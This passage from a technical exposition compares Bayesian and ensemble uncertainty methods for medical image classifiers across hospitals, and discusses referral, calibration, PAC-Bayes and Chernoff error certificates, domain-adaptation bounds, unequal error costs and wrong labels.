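| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 → 91.3% | 78.6 → 84.1% | 90.9 → 97.4% | 86.8 → 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 → 89.9% | 78.8 → 84.3% | 90.3 → 97.2% | 87.5 → 92.4% |
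| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 → 92.4% | 79.4 → 87.1% | 91.6 → 97.8% | 87.6 → 88.0% |

In the 2019 results on US photographs, referral cut the error rate by 44% with dropout but by only 12% with an ordinary network. With the larger networks, it cut the error rate by 71% with dropout and 64% without, so most of the advantage of Bayesian uncertainty over ordinary confidence disappeared, although the dropout network was still more accurate.

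The methods ranked differently on the Indian photographs than on the US ones. Among the larger networks, the mean-field posterior was one of the worst on US photographs and one of the best on Indian ones after referral. A developer choosing on US data would have picked the ensemble of dropout networks, but referral barely helped that ensemble on the Indian photographs.

Band and colleagues conclude that on the Indian photographs, most methods' uncertainty was no better than random referral. That is too harsh for accuracy, which rose for every method when half the cases went to a doctor, but the AUROC fell for most methods. The deep ensemble's AUROC dropped from 0.942 with no referrals to 0.674 with 70% referred, while its accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. Such figures could arise if 15% of the remaining eyes were diseased and the network confidently called two thirds of those healthy. The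 accuracy would then be 90%, and if the missed eyes scored no higher than the healthy ones, the AUROC would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.67. With no referrals, the AUROC was higher in India than in the US, so a hospital that checked only that figure would have had no warning of this drop.

Band and colleagues also trained networks without any photographs of grades 3 and 4, then tested them on those grades. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the cases, and the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to match it. But the ordinary network and the mean-field posterior both classified some severely diseased eyes as healthy with low uncertainty. Referral cannot catch these errors, because no doctor would see the photographs.

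### Other hospitals and newer studies

Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, added records from a Finnish hospital district and compared nine approximate Bayesian methods with an ordinary network. When they trained on US photographs, referring half the Finnish cases raised every method's AUROC, for example from 0.944 to 0.973 with dropout and from 0.939 to 0.964 with the ordinary network. On the Indian photographs, referral lowered it for every method. Referral was also unreliable when networks trained on Finnish data were tested on US data. It helped the dropout network but lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC from 0.891 to 0.865. The ordinary network did surprisingly well overall, and the researchers attribute this to the strong penalty on large weights in their training.

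*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) shows a different kind of failure. The researchers trained five-member ensembles on 5,000 images and calibrated each member. If the members disagreed too much or the probability of cancer was intermediate, the system sent the image to a radiologist. Otherwise it suggested either a needle biopsy or no biopsy. The researchers then applied one such system, without changing its settings, to 614 images from another dataset.

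| Measure | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 84% |

On the original data, the system suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant images, or 0.4%. But it made that suggestion for only about 443 images in all, so about 3% of the suggestions were wrong. On the second dataset, the system sent 84% of cases to a radiologist because of disagreement or intermediate probabilities. That is safer than confident error, but it saves little work. Part of the drop in performance may come from how the researchers cropped the images, since the two datasets marked the nodules differently. Mutual information, which the system used to measure disagreement, also ranked errors less well than the averaged classifier's confidence.

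Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, trained variational networks with an added penalty for confident errors and for correct predictions with high uncertainty. On chest X-rays with three possible diagnoses, the penalty raised accuracy from 95% to 97% and increased the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain from 43% to 90%. But a further correction with two temperatures worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.006 to 0.010, while ordinary temperature scaling improved it to 0.004.

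These X-ray results provide little evidence of how the network would perform at a new hospital. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease, because the images for each diagnosis came from different collections. When they tested it on five kinds of lung abnormality absent from its training data, its best uncertainty score separated them from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.745. The images of these abnormalities came from the same collection as the healthy ones, which may have led the network to diagnose "no disease" confidently.

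*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* provides the broadest recent evidence on real changes of equipment and patients, but it does not cover Bayesian networks. The study trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from different hospitals and tissue slides with different stains. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, had the best calibration overall. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better on changed data than calibrating the finished ensemble. As the earlier example with two calibrated networks showed, calibrating the members first tends to leave an ensemble underconfident on familiar data, and this underconfidence may protect it on unfamiliar data. In the study, better calibration after a change often came with worse calibration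 before it.

Outside imaging, the case for Bayesian networks over simpler methods is also incomplete. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* recommends deep ensembles with recalibration, but found few comparisons with ordinary networks, whose probabilities are often already good. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* compared a dropout network with four simpler models. The high-uncertainty group contained 60% of the network's errors, and accuracy exceeded 95% on the most certain 70% of cases. But random forests and support vector machines were more accurate than the network, and all four simpler models had a lower ECE.

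### Certificates on clinical data

PAC-Bayes certificates for clinical classifiers are hard to find, at least on the preprint server arXiv. One example there is *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021), which reports non-vacuous bounds for deep networks on small medical datasets. It argues that medicine is a natural use for PAC-Bayes because data is hard to spare for a held-out set when few patients have the disease. However, held-out bounds were usually tighter in the earlier comparisons.

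A Chernoff bound, like a PAC-Bayes certificate, covers only new cases from the population that supplied the sample. In the larger retinopathy comparison, the ensemble of dropout networks was wrong on 8.4% of 42,670 US test photographs. If these were independent, the Chernoff bound would limit the ensemble's true error rate to 8.7% with 95% confidence. Its error rate on the Indian photographs was 12.4%, which does not contradict the bound because they came from a different population.

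Independence is also doubtful within the US data, which include both eyes of each patient. If the network were always either right on both of a patient's eyes or wrong on both, the 42,670 photographs would count as only 21,335 independent examples, and the limit would be 8.9%. The difference is small here, but it would matter more in a study with 20 scans from each of 50 patients.

### Why the posterior may not register the change

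A posterior doesn't represent a change of camera, so uncertainty rises on images from a new camera only if the sampled networks happen to disagree about them, as the thyroid ensemble's members apparently did. The earlier deepfake classifier had fairly low uncertainty on fakes from an unfamiliar program, although it was right on only 18% of them. Kose and colleagues also tested a Bayesian detector that looks for signs of blood flow in the face, and it was right on 83% of the same fakes, so the choice of what the network measured helped far more than the distribution over its weights.

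Even a perfect posterior gives the wrong probabilities if the disease becomes more or less common. The thyroid dataset is 71.5% malignant, far above the rate in ordinary clinics. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives an image from that dataset a 50% chance of cancer. Those odds are 1 to 1, compared with 2.51 to 1 for a random image from the dataset, so the image is evidence against cancer by a factor of 2.51. In a clinic where 5% of nodules are malignant, the starting odds are 0.053 to 1. Dividing by 2.51 gives odds of 0.021 to 1, so the same image has about a 2% chance of showing cancer there.

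This correction requires knowing the new prevalence and assumes that malignant nodules look the same in both places, as do benign ones. Both are hard to check without labels from the clinic. Using similar reasoning, Sadib and colleagues estimated that their system's biopsy recommendations would be right 95% of the time if 70% of nodules were malignant, but only 29% of the time if 5% were.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for a new population

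Several researchers have extended PAC-Bayes to domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled data from an old population and only unlabelled data from a new one. For two classes, their approach starts from the earlier relation for majority votes, in which the random classifier's error rate is half the disagreement *d* plus the tandem loss *e* (both draws wrong). Writing this for the old population *S* and the new population *T* and subtracting gives

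$$R_T(Q)=R_S(Q)+\tfrac12\,(d_T-d_S)+(e_T-e_S).$$

*PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) turns this into a bound by replacing the two differences with their absolute values and adding the usual allowance for finite samples. The developer can estimate the old error rate from labelled data and both disagreements from unlabelled data, but needs labels from the new population to estimate the tandem loss there.

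Suppose that at the old hospital single draws are wrong on 10% of scans, and pairs of draws disagree on 16% and are both wrong on 2% (the tandem loss). At a new hospital, pairs disagree on 20% of unlabelled scans. If the tandem loss is still 2%, the new error rate is 12%. If a new scanner causes all the networks to make the same mistakes and the tandem loss is 15%, the error rate is 25%. The developer sees the same 20% disagreement in both cases. In the deepfake example, where the networks mostly agreed and were usually wrong, nearly all the error would come from the tandem loss, which the developer cannot measure.

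*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) adds a second bound, which in its simplest form is

$$R_T(Q)\le\tfrac12\,d_T+\beta\,e_S+\eta.$$

Here *β* is the largest factor by which any kind of case, meaning an input together with its correct class, is more common in the new population than in the old population. The term *η* accounts for cases that never occurred in the old population. If no kind of case is more than three times as common at the new hospital and none is new, the error rate in the example is at most 10% + 3 × 2% = 16%.

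The 3 is hard to justify. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and each input has the same chance of disease as before, a developer can estimate *β* from unlabelled data, though this is hard for images. If doctors at the new hospital diagnose the disease by a different standard, identical scans will have different labels, and the developer can't detect this from unlabelled data. If the new scanner produces images unlike any from the old one, *η* can be as large as 1.

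With more than two classes, two wrong networks can also disagree with each other, so the simple relation between error and disagreement no longer holds. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) derives the first PAC-Bayes adaptation bounds for this case and gives ways to approximate the terms that measure differences between populations. It also uses the bounds to analyse a common method of adapting neural networks. This analysis can help explain when adaptation works, but a bound with an approximated term does not provide the certainty of a risk certificate.

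If a hospital can label some of its own scans, it is simpler to test the network on them. If a fixed network made 60 errors on 500 randomly chosen local scans, the Chernoff bound would limit its local error rate to 15.9% with 95% confidence. This bound is about the same as the 16% above and requires no assumption about how the two hospitals differ.

### Rare diseases and unequal costs

A low certified error rate can hide many missed patients even if the population stays the same. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people in a sample have a disease. Classifier A misses 60 of them and raises 40 false alarms, so its error rate is 1%. Classifier B misses 5 and raises 295 false alarms, so its error rate is 3%. If the posterior equals the prior and *δ* is 0.05, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound certifies that A's error rate is at most about 1.5%. That certificate is correct, and the bound is lower than any B could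 get, but A misses 60% of the people who have the disease. A classifier that labelled everyone healthy would also make 100 errors, so it would get the same certificate as A.

One remedy is to certify a loss that reflects how harmful each error is. The theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, so if a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can set the loss to 1 for a miss and 0.02 for a false alarm. The average loss is then 0.61% for A and 0.11% for B. The certificates are 0.98% and 0.30%, so the better classifier now has the better guarantee. The developer must choose the loss values before seeing the sample or accept a slightly looser certificate for trying several.

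Another remedy is to certify the miss rate separately, using only people who have the disease. The number of sick people in the sample then matters more than its total size, and here only 100 of the 10,000 people have the disease. B missed 5% of them, but the certified limit on its miss rate would be 16% even with no divergence between posterior and prior. With 100 examples, a divergence of 50 nats adds 0.5 to the right-hand side of the bound, compared with 0.005 for 10,000, and would raise the limit above 50%.

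When some errors are worse than others, it also changes which probabilities need to be accurate. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should investigate whenever the risk exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Confusing a risk of 1% with one of 3% can then lead to the wrong decision, but it adds almost nothing to the ECE. Entropy is a poor referral score because it is highest at a risk of 50%, far from the 2% threshold.

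For graded diseases, entropy also does not reflect how far apart the possible grades are. A prediction split equally between grades 0 and 1 has the same entropy as one split equally between grades 0 and 4. When Jaskari and colleagues used networks to predict all five retinopathy grades, referring cases by a score based on the squared distance between grades improved agreement with the doctors on the Finnish hospital data, but referring them by entropy did not.

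Training methods for rare classes can distort a network's predicted probabilities. Filos and colleagues gave each class equal total weight in the training objective, so a diseased eye counted about four times as much as a healthy one. A network that fits this objective perfectly would output a risk of about 50% when the true risk is 20%. This may be useful for referral, because cases with a 20% risk have the highest entropy, but the output is no longer a calibrated probability. The weighted likelihood also counts each diseased eye as several independent observations, which makes the posterior too narrow where those examples determine the weights.

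Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on rare classes. Xu and colleagues used their new penalty to train a variational network to classify seven kinds of skin lesion. The network was right 85% of the time, but its average accuracy across the seven classes was only 66%. The most common class made up 72% of the test images, while the rarest had eight images, too few to estimate the network's calibration on that class with any precision.

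### Wrong labels

Both approaches assume that the labels are correct. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, a perfect classifier has a measured error rate of 10%, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% has a measured rate of 14%. The certificate is then too pessimistic. Leibig and colleagues note that an easy image with a wrong label should produce a confident prediction that is counted as an error, so checking such cases by hand could help clean the data.

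Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous. If the specialists who graded the training and test photographs all overlooked the same early sign of disease, the network would learn to overlook it too. It could still have a very low certified error rate, high confidence and apparently excellent calibration. An independent panel can limit the damage by checking a random sample of labels. As with the surrogate networks earlier, the true error rate is at most the certified rate plus the rate of wrong labels. A certificate of 5% and a label error rate of at most 3% guarantee a true error rate of at most 8%, provided the panel is right.
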